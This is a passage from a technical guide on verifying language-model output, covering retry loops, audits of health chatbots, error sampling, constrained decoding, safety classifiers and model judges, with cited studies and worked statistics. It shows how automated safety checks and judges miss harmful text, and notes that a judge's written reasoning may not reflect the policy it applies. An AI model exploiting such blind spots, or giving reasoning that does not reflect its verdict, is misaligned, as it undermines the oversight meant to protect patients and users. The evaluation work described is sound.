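An extra check can also make the released text worse. It can only turn a draft's pass into a failure, but if it rejects good drafts that passed the earlier checks more often than bad ones that did, a larger share of the drafts that pass will be bad. In one of Han's examples, each check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and only 30% of wrong ones. Adding checks helps at first, but accuracy eventually falls towards zero because almost every correct answer fails at least one check, while a few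 wrong answers pass nearly every time.

A developer can also make the loop stop when the evidence for a passing draft is too weak. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) proposes a rule that limits how often the loop accepts wrong drafts, even if the model adapts to the check. The rule needs a log of past runs in which someone reliable, such as a clinician, has labelled every draft right or wrong. The software compares the new draft's scores with those of logged drafts to calculate an evidence value, which averages at most 1 for wrong drafts. It releases the draft only if the value is high enough.

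For a limit of 1% false accepts, spread equally over three drafts, the basic version of the rule requires a value of 300 to release a draft. The value can't exceed the number of logged wrong drafts from the same round plus one, so the log needs at least 299 wrong drafts from that round. If one draft in ten is wrong, that means labelling about 3,000 runs. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on protein design, where a fast program predicts a protein's structure and a slower one provides the reliable judgment.

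The rule can't make a weak check informative. The clinic's three original checks pass 95% of good drafts and 39% of bad ones, counting both gross and subtle errors. A good draft is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a bad one. The rule requires a ratio of 300, so it would withhold the reminders and send patients the fallback.

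## Measuring what the checks let through

Because a loop's log doesn't show which of the released drafts were bad, people have to read text that has passed.

### The Woebot trial

The makers of the mental-health app Woebot did this for every generated reply in their trial. Starting in October 2023, Campellone and colleagues had 160 American adults use the app for two weeks. A language model wrote some of the replies for 81 of them, and the other 79 used a version without generated text.

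Rule-based checks were only part of the protection. A classifier flagged messages suggesting that users might harm themselves or others, and the software never sent those messages to the language model. Another model detected off-topic messages so that the app could steer the user back to the conversation. The prompt prohibited diagnoses, medical advice, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. Microsoft's content filter examined each prompt and reply, and the app's format and banned-word checks ran last.

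After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled their disagreements. They found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions, but they noted four undesired replies outside these categories. Three were in Spanish, all to one user in a single session, apparently because the user had written "bien". The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. The app replied that alcohol is often the cause, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". A therapist would probably have stopped that sentence, but it contains nothing for a banned-word list to match.

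Campellone and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the guardrails, but not how often any check rejected a reply. The word list may have prevented violations, or it may never have blocked a reply, in which case the model and its prompt would have achieved the same result without it. The researchers suggest a further study to measure what each layer contributes. They also conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but the reviewers scored replies on the four prohibitions and did not check facts.

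All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and the team that ran the trial also judged the replies. The trial excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or were planning it. Newer models, which make different mistakes, have long since replaced the trial's main model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

### What zero failures can prove

If a share *p* of all replies is bad and replies are independent, the chance that *n* replies contain no bad one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* replies without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Woebot's 2,207 replies, the limit is 0.14%, or about one reply in 740. At that upper limit, an app that sent a million replies a month would send about 1,360 bad ones.

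Replies to the same user are not independent, as the three Spanish ones show. The 81 users received about 27 generated replies each. A standard correction divides the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per user and *r* is the correlation between two replies to the same user. If *r* is 0.1, the 2,207 replies are equivalent to about 609 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to 0.49%. If one bad reply meant that all of that user's replies were bad, the effective sample size would be 81, and the limit would be 3.7%.

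Perfect scores on small tests are even less informative. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit of Ash, another mental-health chatbot. In a test on 600 sessions, a model judge flagged all six that clinicians had linked to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With six cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 54.1% to 100%. The judge passed 589 sessions, all of them harmless, so the interval for the share of its passes that are correct is much narrower, from 99.4% to 100%.

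In the audit of 20,000 real sessions, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the app's safety classifier had missed. If the judge that selected sessions for the clinicians caught only 54% of such cases, the true number would be close to 150. In the first half of the audit, the chatbot itself had still given the user a crisis line in 42 of the 45 missed cases.

By the same calculation, a developer has to read ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) texts, where *p* is the error rate, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The last column of the table is calculated for a developer who notices only four errors in five.

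| True error rate | Texts needed if the reader notices every error | Texts needed if the reader notices 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

A developer can't estimate the error rate from a single error. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point requires about 1,520 texts.

The clinic would need fewer, because in the earlier example 4.25% of its released reminders have a subtle error. A nurse who reads 69 of them has a 95% chance of coming across at least one error, but to notice a wrong date she has to compare each reminder with the patient's booking.

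### What reviewers found in text that had passed

*AEGIX PULSE* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a commercial system that writes social-media posts for companies. For the evaluation, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 864 posts in Chinese for 96 invented tasks. Every post passed the code's checks for prohibited expressions and tag format, and all but one met the limit on title length. Two people then reviewed 240 of the posts, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that 63 of the 240 (26%) had a factual error or broke some other requirement of the task.

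A loop that used only these three rules would have regenerated one of the 864 posts. The full product also has a validator that checks facts and brand requirements and can request repairs, but the researchers switched it off for this experiment, so the results don't show how many of the 63 faulty posts the validator would have fixed.

The 26% figure is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. For both main quality scores, the first two reviewers agreed no more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0). They also disagreed 120 times about whether a post contained a violation.

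A model judge was much more consistent. When it scored the same post three times for how well it fitted the task, the scores were within one point of each other 99% of the time. However, the human reviewers and the judge favored different ways of prompting the writer in three of the experiment's four comparisons. Because the reviewers disagreed so much, it is hard to know whether they or the judge were right. The judging also cost 15 times as much as writing the posts. Zhao and colleagues work for the company that makes the product.

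Three education projects used language models as checkers, which can detect faults that a word list can't. Their reviewers still found many problems:

- Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, had GPT-5.5 write Korean exam questions and audit them against 11 criteria. A weaker model also had to get each question wrong, as a sign that it wasn't too easy. Questions that failed went back once for revision.
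- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriMath*, generated mathematics questions for Vietnamese schools. The model that wrote a question also verified it, and had to approve it three times in a row. The loop allowed up to three repairs.
- Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, describe a study app made by their company, Campus AI, in which a panel of models filters the exercises.

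| Source | Automatic result | Human result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 623 of 1,964 questions passed | Defects in 49 of 301 passed questions (16%) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Accepted questions for 47 of 50 requests, with each of two models | At most 56.8% ready for use |
| Beauchesne and colleagues | About 64% of exercises passed | 13.5% of 446 passed exercises not good, including 2.2% with factual errors |

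The human results aren't directly comparable, because a question can be correct without being ready for an exam. In Campus AI's exercises, confusing wording was more common than factual errors (5.6% compared with 2.2%), and another 3.6% had more than one valid answer. The Vietnamese teachers rejected questions for bad formatting, invalid statements and missing steps in the solutions.

Three approvals from the model that wrote the question are also not independent checks. People can supply feedback that the model's own checks lack. When Kim and colleagues sent the 49 defective questions back with the reviewers' explanations, 35 of the revised versions passed a new human review.

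### Sampling released and rejected text

Reviewers should check a random sample of texts, including some that raised no alarm. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The study covers all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes, a public information service run by a German foundation. The chatbot's prompt prohibits diagnoses, dosage advice and recommendations to change treatment. A separate model rated every conversation after this period, so it could not block any replies. It rated 1,803 as good.

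A reviewer read the 224 conversations that the model had flagged or users had criticised, and passed 45 to specialists. Neurologists confirmed critical failures in five. In one, a user expressed suicidal thoughts shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts. The neurologists then read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the model had rated good and found critical errors in four. In one, the chatbot recommended an unsuitable drug for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it mistook one Parkinson's drug for a different one.

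If 4% of all the conversations rated as good had such errors, that would be about 72 conversations. The 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8% corresponds to 29 to 177 conversations. A review limited to flagged conversations and complaints would probably have missed most of the critical errors. A restricted-term list would not have been practical, because 45.7% of conversations concerned medication and users needed the chatbot to name drugs.

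Each neurologist read a different half of the sample, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. The service also didn't identify its users, so several conversations may have come from the same person.

A classroom trial by Google and the tutoring platform Eedi shows how an audit can leave out the outputs that a check approved. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors read all 3,617 of a model's messages before students saw them. They approved 2,691 without changes and edited or replaced the other 926. A later review found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the researchers reported as an error rate of 0.1% for all the messages. But the review covered only the messages the tutors had changed, so it would not have counted a wrong explanation that a tutor had approved.

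Reviewing a sample of rejected drafts shows whether the rules are too strict. In the clinic's earlier example, the checks reject about 106 of every 1,000 drafts, and 45 of those are good. A nurse who read 100 rejected drafts should find about 43 that the clinic could have sent. If she found 80, the clinic would need to find out which rule was responsible, which might be a ban on a word that patients need to read.

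### Planting known errors

A developer can also add errors to correct texts and count how many the checks catch. This takes much less reading than searching ordinary outputs for rare errors. If the clinic changed the date in 100 reminders that had passed its three original checks, those checks would probably catch none. The booking check from the earlier example should catch about 75. The clinic should run this test on a copy of the system so that no patient receives a false date.

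Real drafts are a good source of ideas for planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues print a question as the model wrote it, before verification. It asks for the integral of (2*x* + 1)e^(*x*² + *x*) from 0 to 1 and gives e² − 1 as the correct answer, option A. Option D is e^(*x*² + *x*) evaluated between 0 and 1, which also equals e² − 1. The question has four options and one marked answer, as the format requires, but two of the options are correct.

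Planted errors test the checks only against the kinds of fault the developer thought to include. A team that had never considered hangovers would not have planted an error like Woebot's cheerful reply, so random samples are still necessary.

The developer should report overall accuracy and, separately, the share of bad texts that the checks catch. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026), a review of 14 research reports, found that high accuracy often accompanied poor detection of flaws. This happens because most texts are good. If 4% of reminders have the wrong date, a check that passes every reminder is 96% accurate but catches no errors.

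### Logging rules and retries

The log should record every rule that failed and the number of the draft that passed. Without the draft number, retries can hide a large difference between two versions of a system. Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, had Llama 3.1 70B modify short programs for robot arms. The model produced ten drafts for each program, and a rule-based validator checked them. For one task, inserting an extra movement, the researchers tried prompts in English and German.

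| Result for the inserted movement | English prompt | German prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten drafts passed | 91.97% of programs | 91.86% of programs |
| All ten drafts passed | 39.88% of programs | 18.95% of programs |

The second row shows that the model was much less reliable with the German prompt, so a loop using it would need more drafts, even though the two prompts look equally good with enough retries. The record of individual rules showed that on the programs the model never got right, it mostly altered parts of the original instruction or added unnecessary ones. But the validator also decided which programs counted as correct, and nobody reported checking the passes by hand, so the percentages are pass rates and the share of working programs could be lower.

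A detailed log helps reviewers see why a check made a mistake. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), clinicians wrote the safety rules for mental-health chatbots, and software can recalculate each verdict from a named rule and sixteen facts. A clinician who disagrees with a verdict can see whether the software got a fact wrong or the rule itself needs changing. The researchers note that this makes verdicts easier to inspect but doesn't establish that they are clinically sound.

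### Testing on examples the checks have not seen

Developers usually adjust a check until it works on their own examples, so its score on those examples overstates its accuracy on new ones. *Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise coach with a safety filter. The filter is a prompted model, and when it judges a message harmful, a model rewrites the message. The team tuned the filter's prompts on 400 examples. The filter classified 92% of those correctly, but only 85% of 100 new examples written by ten outside researchers. For mental-health messages, accuracy fell from 100% to 80%.

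The *Bloom* team then decided that seven of the 100 outside labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the overall score to 91%. Outside labels contain mistakes, but developers who correct them after a test can also convince themselves that changes which improve their score are justified. The team reported both scores, so readers can judge for themselves.

The test of the rewritten messages was weaker because the team reused the same filter. It still classified about 1% or fewer of them as harmful, but it probably missed any kind of harm that it couldn't detect in the original messages.

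The clinic should keep every reminder that led to a complaint and use it to confirm that the corrected checks still catch the fault. But once someone has changed a rule because of a reminder, catching that reminder again is weak evidence of how many new errors get through. To estimate that, the clinic needs recent reminders that weren't used to write the rules.

### Checking the reviewers

Human reviewers miss errors too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited notes that a model had drafted. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert labelled summaries of 522 customer-service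 cases. On almost every measure, a model's labels matched the expert's better than the majority vote of ordinary human annotators did.

Agreement also depends on what is being rated. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that automatic and human ratings of a customer-service agent agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy. A clinic can expect reviewers to agree about a date more often than about whether a message is too cheerful.

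When two people rate part of a sample, their agreement indicates how reliable the other ratings are. Beauchesne and colleagues had two teachers rate only 37 of their 446 exercises. Both teachers rated 26 of the 37 (70%) as good, which makes the overall figure of 86.5% less certain. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54.

The clinic could also add reminders containing planted errors to the nurse's sample without telling her which ones they are. Suppose she finds eight of ten planted errors, and three real errors among 300 released reminders. She appears to notice about 80% of errors, so the estimated number of real errors is 3/0.8, or 3.75. This raises the estimated error rate from 1% to 1.25%.

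## Preventing violations while the text is written

A regeneration loop rejects a draft only after the model has finished it. Constrained decoding prevents violations by removing, at each step, every token that would make it impossible to complete the text within the rules. Engineers use it mainly to get output that other software can read, and OpenAI and Google build it into their commercial APIs.

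### How constrained decoding works

The developer first describes the legal texts in a grammar, a set of rules such as "a date is a weekday, a number and a month". A program called a parser then follows the text as it grows and keeps track of what the grammar allows next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the parser's job as taking the unfinished text and returning the tokens that may follow it. For each token, the process has five steps:

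1. The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The parser finds the tokens after which the text could still become legal.
3. The software sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. This is called masking.
4. The software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token from them.
5. The parser adds that token to the text and moves to its new position in the grammar.

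Suppose the clinic's grammar requires a weekday, and the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.5, "Thursday" 0.3 and "tomorrow" 0.2. Masking removes "tomorrow" and raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. The output is now certain to contain a weekday, but "Tuesday", the wrong day, is still more likely than "Thursday", the right one.

Masking suits rules that software can apply to an unfinished text, such as a format, a list of allowed values, a simple ban or a maximum length. It can't enforce relevance, truth or a kind tone, because these depend on the meaning of the whole text and often on facts outside it.

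A mask that enforces a maximum length can cut off a closing warning, just as a token cap can. If the grammar also requires a full stop at the end, the truncated text will look like a complete sentence.

### Why banning tokens doesn't ban a word

Some interfaces let developers ban individual tokens. If the clinic banned the token "dose", the model could still write the word as "do" followed by "se", or letter by letter. A four-letter word can be divided into tokens in eight ways, and many vocabularies also have separate tokens for "Dose" and for "dose" with a space in front. Banning all the pieces would block harmless words such as "do".

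Tracking characters works better. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that collects the characters of the current word, however the model has divided them into tokens. The Aho–Corasick algorithm can also check text as it is generated. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to recognise tags that switch the model from free text to a fixed format, and a developer could use it in the same way to detect banned terms. After "Take your usual do", the software would block any token that completed "dose".

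The model would then have to finish a word it had already started, and it might write "dosage", so the patient would get the same advice. Backtracking to the start of the phrase avoids the half-written word, but the model can still choose a synonym.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested how well models can convey meaning under such a ban. They asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". The models still gave the right verdict for 76% to 86% of reviews, 6 to 9 percentage points fewer than with the usual labels. The researchers consider this promising for content filtering because a model can still give a useful answer when certain words are banned. However, a model can also still give harmful advice by using words that are allowed.

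### How masking changes what the model writes

Suppose a model starts a reminder with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. Opening A leads into advice about medicines, so only 10% of its continuations are legal. Every continuation of B is legal. In 100 drafts, the model would write nine legal texts that start with A and ten that start with B.

| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
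|---|---|---|
| One unchecked draft | 90% | 10% |
| Regenerating until a draft is legal | 47% | 53% |
| Masking token by token | 90% | 10% |

Both openings are legal so far, so the mask doesn't affect the choice between them. It takes effect only after the model has chosen A, when it forces the text into one of A's rare legal continuations. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the general problem: masking commits the model to an opening even if the opening's most probable continuations are errors, which makes texts the model would seldom write more likely.

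Blind retries keep the model's relative preferences among legal texts. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets the same goal for constrained decoding. If the model would write one legal text twice as often as another, it should still do so under the constraint. But regeneration takes many drafts when few of them are legal. In the example, it takes 5.3 drafts on average to get a legal one, and with the clinic's limit of three drafts, 53% of requests would end in the fallback.

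Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to restore the relative probabilities that the model assigns to legal texts, while keeping the output legal. The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to write a legal text. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which become 47% and 53% after rescaling to total 100%. Calculating the chance of a legal text exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it.

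ASAp, a method from 2024, records the dead ends it reaches while sampling and makes them less likely in later attempts. Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, a method that needs less computation. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record the parser's position at every token, and train a small model to predict from that position whether the finished text will be legal. They tested it on 14 grammars for logical formulas, using a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. The table shows the average distance from the ideal distribution, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

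| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage, because ASAp improves as it collects samples and Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples per grammar. Running it to the end would have taken too long. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for one output, while SHIM took three or four seconds. SHIM's results on database queries were mixed, and plain masking came closest to the ideal on one of the four.

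*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model while the grammar restricts its output, and rewards complete outputs. The model can then learn to avoid openings that lead to endings the grammar allows but that are poor.

### Coverage and speed

In practice, the guarantee depends on whether the software supports every rule the developer writes. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected almost 10,000 real schemas, which describe the fields and values that a JSON output may contain. A small Llama model wrote one output for each schema with each of several constrained-decoding programs. The table shows the percentage of schemas for which the output complied.

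| Program | Function calls | Easy schemas from GitHub | Hard schemas from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90 | 65 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 41 |
| Llama.cpp | 95 | 75 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 3 |

Some failures were timeouts or schemas that a program refused to process, which a developer notices at once. It is more dangerous if a program accepts a schema and then fails to enforce part of it. In an official test suite with 45 categories of rules, XGrammar let through invalid outputs in 38 categories and Guidance in one. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but all its outputs for those complied. These results are from early 2025 and the programs have changed since, but as Geng and colleagues advise, a developer still needs to check the output afterwards if the software may not enforce every rule.

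Masking can be fast. In the function-call tests, the model alone took 15.4 milliseconds per token, Outlines about 30 and Guidance 6.4. Guidance was faster than the model alone because it doesn't run the model where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as a field's name. The 2026 version of XGrammar prepares a new set of tool descriptions in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor took more than a second, and Li and colleagues measured total delays within 6% of unconstrained generation.

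### Does a required format make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether format constraints harm reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which requests for JSON, XML or YAML lowered accuracy, and stricter formats lowered it more. It also cites a later causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Part of the disagreement arises because developers who switch on constrained decoding often change the prompt as well, for example by asking for JSON. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the two changes separately on mathematics, science and logic. Across six open models, average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added, so most of the loss came from the format request.

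Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the lost accuracy. It improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Recent closed models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost little or nothing even in a single call.

In one case, the mask clearly caused the drop in performance. GPT-5.4 nano lost about 59 percentage points on mathematics when the mask enforced XML, but under three when the XML instruction was only in the prompt. With the mask, it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON.

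Nguyen and colleagues defend constrained decoding with a proof. If *Z* is the share of probability that falls on legal tokens at a given step, masking changes the probability of a legal text as follows:

```
probability with masking = probability without masking / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)
```

No *Z* is greater than 1, so masking can't make a correct answer less likely than it would be in a single unchecked draft, provided the answer is legal and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The distortion described above appears when masking is compared with regeneration. Opening B has a 10% chance both in an unchecked draft and with masking, but a 53% chance with regeneration.

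In experiments with ten open models, masking matched or improved accuracy whenever the prompt stayed the same. Rules about the answer itself gave the most consistent gains. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, requiring exactly four letters raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. One model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", a mistake the rule prevents. Enforcing only the format sometimes raised accuracy by more, partly because the strict scoring counted a correct answer as wrong if the model wrapped its JSON in formatting marks.

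*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found the opposite in models small enough to run on phones. In the main test, enforcing a JSON schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in JSON that a program couldn't use. Counting only usable answers, accuracy fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

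A second test gives stronger evidence that a mask can make outputs less accurate. Ray had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid with or without the mask, but the mask cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as a 180-minute meeting when the user had asked for 30 minutes.

The proof covers only an exact sequence of tokens, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict it. A program that reads JSON usually ignores spacing and field order, while a mask may allow only one version. If the mask blocked the version in which the model would have answered correctly, accuracy could fall. Ray's experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

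For program code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that the effect of constraining the output depends on how closely the grammar matches the language the task requires. With a good match, a 2-billion-parameter model gained more from the constraint than a 32-billion-parameter model did. A developer can avoid most of the risk by letting the model reason in free text, constraining only the final answer, and measuring correct answers before and after turning on the mask.

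### Valid form and wrong content

A valid output can still contain false information. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema to fill in. The texts were encyclopedia passages, text extracted from document images, and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the schema in 99.3% of its outputs. It filled in 79.8% of the values correctly, and only 46.9% of its outputs were correct in every field.

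The highest share of correct values for any model was 83.0% on the encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings, which were much longer. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong when the expected value was "American", so some of these errors would do no harm. But a wrong value in a valid field is easy to overlook because the output looks orderly, and a retry loop that checks only the format won't catch it.

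### Approved templates

A template restricts the model more than any grammar does, because people approve the wording before the system goes live. Roller and colleagues report how this worked in the telemedicine service mentioned earlier, which uses model-drafted templates to message kidney-transplant patients it monitors at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Every night, software applies fixed rules to each patient's data, selects a template and fills in details such as the appointment date. Staff can send, edit or discard the suggested message, so no message goes out without human review.

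Between May 2024 and March 2026, the system produced 22,157 suggestions.

| Type of message | Suggestions | Sent unchanged | Edited and sent | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 4,949 | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
| Reminder to submit measurements | 14,240 | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Warning about an abnormal value | 2,968 | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

Warnings could be unsuitable to send even though their wording was approved. The system updates its copy of the records once a day, at 4 a.m., so a nurse had often phoned a patient with a fever before the suggestion appeared. In other cases, staff knew that an unusual value was normal for that patient. The figures show how often staff used the suggestions, but nobody measured how many of the sent messages contained errors.

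For the clinic's appointment reminders, a template would be safer than masking or regeneration. Code would copy "Thursday 14 May at 9:20" from Maria's booking, so the model could not change it to Tuesday. A wrong date could then come only from the booking system, an outdated copy of it or a fault in the code. Templates are less useful for answering patients' letters, because nobody can prepare a reply to every possible question.

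### When to prevent and when to retry

Masking is the better choice when the rule concerns only the form of the text and any version that follows the rule is acceptable. It needs one draft, while a regeneration loop may need several or end in the fallback. However, the model interface must support the rule. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the interfaces for Claude and Grok offered constrained decoding only for JSON.

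When a violation suggests that the rest of the draft is bad, regeneration is safer than masking or backtracking, which can change the wording of harmful advice but leave the advice in place. A developer who masks terms that suggest a bad draft should log how much probability the mask removed at each step.

Many systems need both masking, which can guarantee the fields and allowed values, and checks, which can then compare the content with the booking or look for signs of harm. The software should also check the format, because a token cap can cut off a masked output before it is complete. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a small model produced readable JSON in only 88.4% of cases even with the mask, probably because it reached the 600-token limit.

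## Safety classifiers and model judges

The clinic's model could still write "Take two of the white ones tonight", no matter how many dosage terms the clinic bans. A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. It can catch that sentence because it learns from examples instead of searching for listed words. A model judge is a language model that decides whether a draft meets the criteria in the judge's prompt. Either can serve as a check in a regeneration loop. Both can respond to meaning, but their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a word list.

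### How a safety classifier works

Developers train a safety classifier on texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the classifier so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier can then score new text, for example from 0 to 1, and a draft fails if its score reaches a threshold the developer chooses.

Suppose the clinic trains a classifier to detect treatment advice, and it gives these invented scores:

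| Draft | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take two of the white ones tonight. | 0.94 | Fails | Fails |
| Skip your tablets if you feel dizzy. | 0.71 | Fails | Passes |
| Bring your tablets with you on Thursday. | 0.58 | Fails | Passes |
| See you on Tuesday 12 May. (wrong day) | 0.02 | Passes | Passes |

The lower threshold blocks a harmless request to bring tablets, and the higher one lets dangerous advice through. No threshold would catch the wrong date, because the classifier has no access to the booking.

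Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Some examples came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifiers would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen language models voted on the labels for unlabelled texts. Their labels closely matched human ones on a test set, but any mistake the models shared could have entered the training data.

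Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts that some applications would allow and others would not. To find them, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on different mixes of harmful and harmless examples, and gave the label to texts on which the two disagreed. A developer can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

### How a model judge works

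*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt for its judges. The prompt contains the conversation, a summary of what the user wants, three criteria (fit with the user's intent, usefulness and clarity) and a description of what each score from 0 to 10 means. The judge returns a short explanation and a score in a machine-readable format. A regeneration loop could require a score of at least 8 and, if an output scores lower, put the explanation in the error message for a re-ask.

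A developer can change a judge's criteria just by editing the prompt. Changing a classifier's policy usually means retraining it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are judges that OpenAI trained to apply whatever written policy the developer supplies. OpenAI recommends them for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where explaining the verdict matters more than speed.

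The explanation can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' written reasoning may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they are applying.

Higher scores from a judge don't always mean that users are happier. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant in conversations with a simulated user and had two judges score the results. With that simulated user, the average score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time. The researchers blame the unrealistic simulated user, since an assistant trained with a more realistic one and the same judges won 58.1% of comparisons. A developer who tests a loop on artificial conversations could be misled in the same way.

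### Regenerating until a classifier passes the text

Suh and colleagues also used a classifier to protect the 283 people in their study, who compared pairs of assistants on writing tasks. The software sent each response to OpenAI's moderation classifier before displaying it. If the classifier flagged a response, the software suppressed it and generated replacements until one passed.

This is a blind retry with no stated limit on the number of attempts, so a request that produced flagged text every time would have kept the participant waiting indefinitely.

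No participant used the report button, though each saw at least ten responses, for a total of at least 2,830. But people writing blog posts, stories and personal statements seldom receive harmful text, and the researchers don't say how many responses the classifier blocked. As in the Woebot trial, the result would look the same if the filter had never blocked anything.

### Where word filters and newer classifiers disagree

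Stranisci and colleagues compared the two word lists and two older classifiers from their audit with three newer safety classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came out of a research benchmark. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
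| Llama Guard 3 | | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | 0.34 | | 0.60 |

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with a list of mostly sexual words than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any of the newer classifiers.

The researchers also ran the newer classifiers on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each classifier labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) unsafe.

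| Classifier | Largest categories among its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Crimes without violence (24.0%), sensitive political subjects (22.8%), sexual material (19.7%) |
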